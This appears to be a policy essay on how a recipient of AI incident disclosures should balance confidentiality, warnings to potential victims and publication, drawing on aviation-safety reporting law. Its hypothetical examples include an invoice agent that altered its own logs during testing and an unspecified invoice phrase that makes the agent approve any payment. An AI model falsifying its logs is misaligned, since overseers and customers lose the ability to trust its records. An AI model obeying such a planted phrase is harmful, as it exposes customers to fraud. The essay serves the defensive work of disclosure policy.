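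A recipient who is allowed but not required to warn people may not do so. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended that he receive psychiatric hospital treatment, but no doctor told the airline or the authorities. German law let doctors break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but they risked prosecution if they did so without justification. French investigators called for clearer rules on when public safety should come before confidentiality.

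A recipient's analysts would need similar clarity, and protection for reasonable mistakes. The European Union regulation urges countries not to prosecute officials who assess aviation reports if their decisions were reasonable at the time but later proved wrong. Without such protection, analysts might warn about everything.

The remaining answer is automatic referral, under which every report above a stated level of severity goes to an enforcer. It leaves analysts with less discretion and lets developers know the rule in advance. NASA handles crimes and accidents this way, but it is usually clear whether an aircraft accident has happened, whereas the severity of an AI flaw is an estimate of what could happen. A developer's lawyers would therefore argue that its flaws fall just below the threshold. Automatic referral might also send enforcers old problems that no longer endanger anyone.

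The table compares the three answers. It assumes that under a duty to warn, the recipient tells whoever can prevent the harm.

| What the recipient learns | Absolute confidence | Narrow duty to warn | Automatic referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice agent altered logs in a test and is not yet on sale | Keeps it confidential | Keeps it confidential | Keeps it confidential |
| An agent's stolen password still opens a stranger's system | Urges the developer to tell the owner | Tells the owner | Tells the enforcer only if the break-in is severe enough |
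| A public model may help someone make a virus | Urges the developer to withdraw it | Tells an authority that can restrict it | Tells the enforcer |
| A flaw could have killed many people, but the developer fixed it before release | Keeps it confidential | Keeps it confidential | Tells the enforcer |

The narrow duty to warn works best here because it protects the haulage company without affecting the developer that fixed its model. Warning should be required rather than just permitted, and imminent danger should be defined in writing. Automatic referral would still make sense for events that are easy to recognise, such as a death. An authority that received a warning should be able to restrict the product but not use the warning to impose a fine.

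Some developers close to the threshold would still keep quiet. The EU regulation requires aviation authorities and the justice system to agree in advance how they will balance prosecutions against the continued supply of safety information. A recipient of AI disclosures could publish a similar agreement, with examples of what it would pass on, so that developers would not have to guess.

A warning also achieves little if nobody can act on it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would create a federal power to halt dangerous models, but neither is law. Until Congress creates that power, an American recipient might have to warn the companies that run the model on their servers, or the people it could harm, and hope that they respond.

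### What victims and the public are owed

People need different information depending on what they can do with it. A customer of the invoice company needs to know which payments the agent handled, when its logs became unreliable and how to check those payments against bank records, but does not need the engineers' theories about training. The developer should send the notice, because it knows who its customers are, and the recipient of the disclosure should check that it has done so.

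Notice must also reach victims while evidence still exists. EU law requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attack builds gradually. A victim who learns of a break-in seven months later may be unable to find out what the agent took. Victims who hear early can also give the recipient new information. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify others.

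The public more often needs to know what can be learned from a report than who was involved. Under the EU aviation regulation, each country must publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymised information about what people have reported and what the authorities have done. Countries may also publish individual anonymised reports, much as NASA does in *CALLBACK*. Under the regulation, anonymising a report means removing the names of the reporter and the company, along with details that would reveal either. But the European Commission found that readers could still sometimes work out who was involved, especially in small organisations.

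An AI recipient should name the product if customers need the name to avoid harm and the developer has not warned them. Customers still using the invoice agent can't protect themselves if they read only that an unnamed agent alters its logs. If the developer has withdrawn the agent and contacted every customer, publishing the name would do little except embarrass the developer, and it might lead other developers to report less.

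Some details help attackers more than defenders. Suppose a particular phrase in an invoice makes the agent approve any payment. The recipient could immediately advise customers to have a person approve large payments, but keep the phrase secret until the developer has fixed the agent. The recipient should set a date for full publication, as with an evaluator's findings, but publish sooner if criminals start using the phrase.

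Fixed delays work less well for models that anyone can download. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't force people to replace the copies they already have. Publishing the phrase after 90 days would expose everyone who had not updated. Keeping it secret would make it harder for them to test their own copies. The recipient could privately give the phrase to companies that run the model and publish only the protective steps, but individual users wouldn't receive the phrase and might not learn how the attack worked until someone tried it on them.
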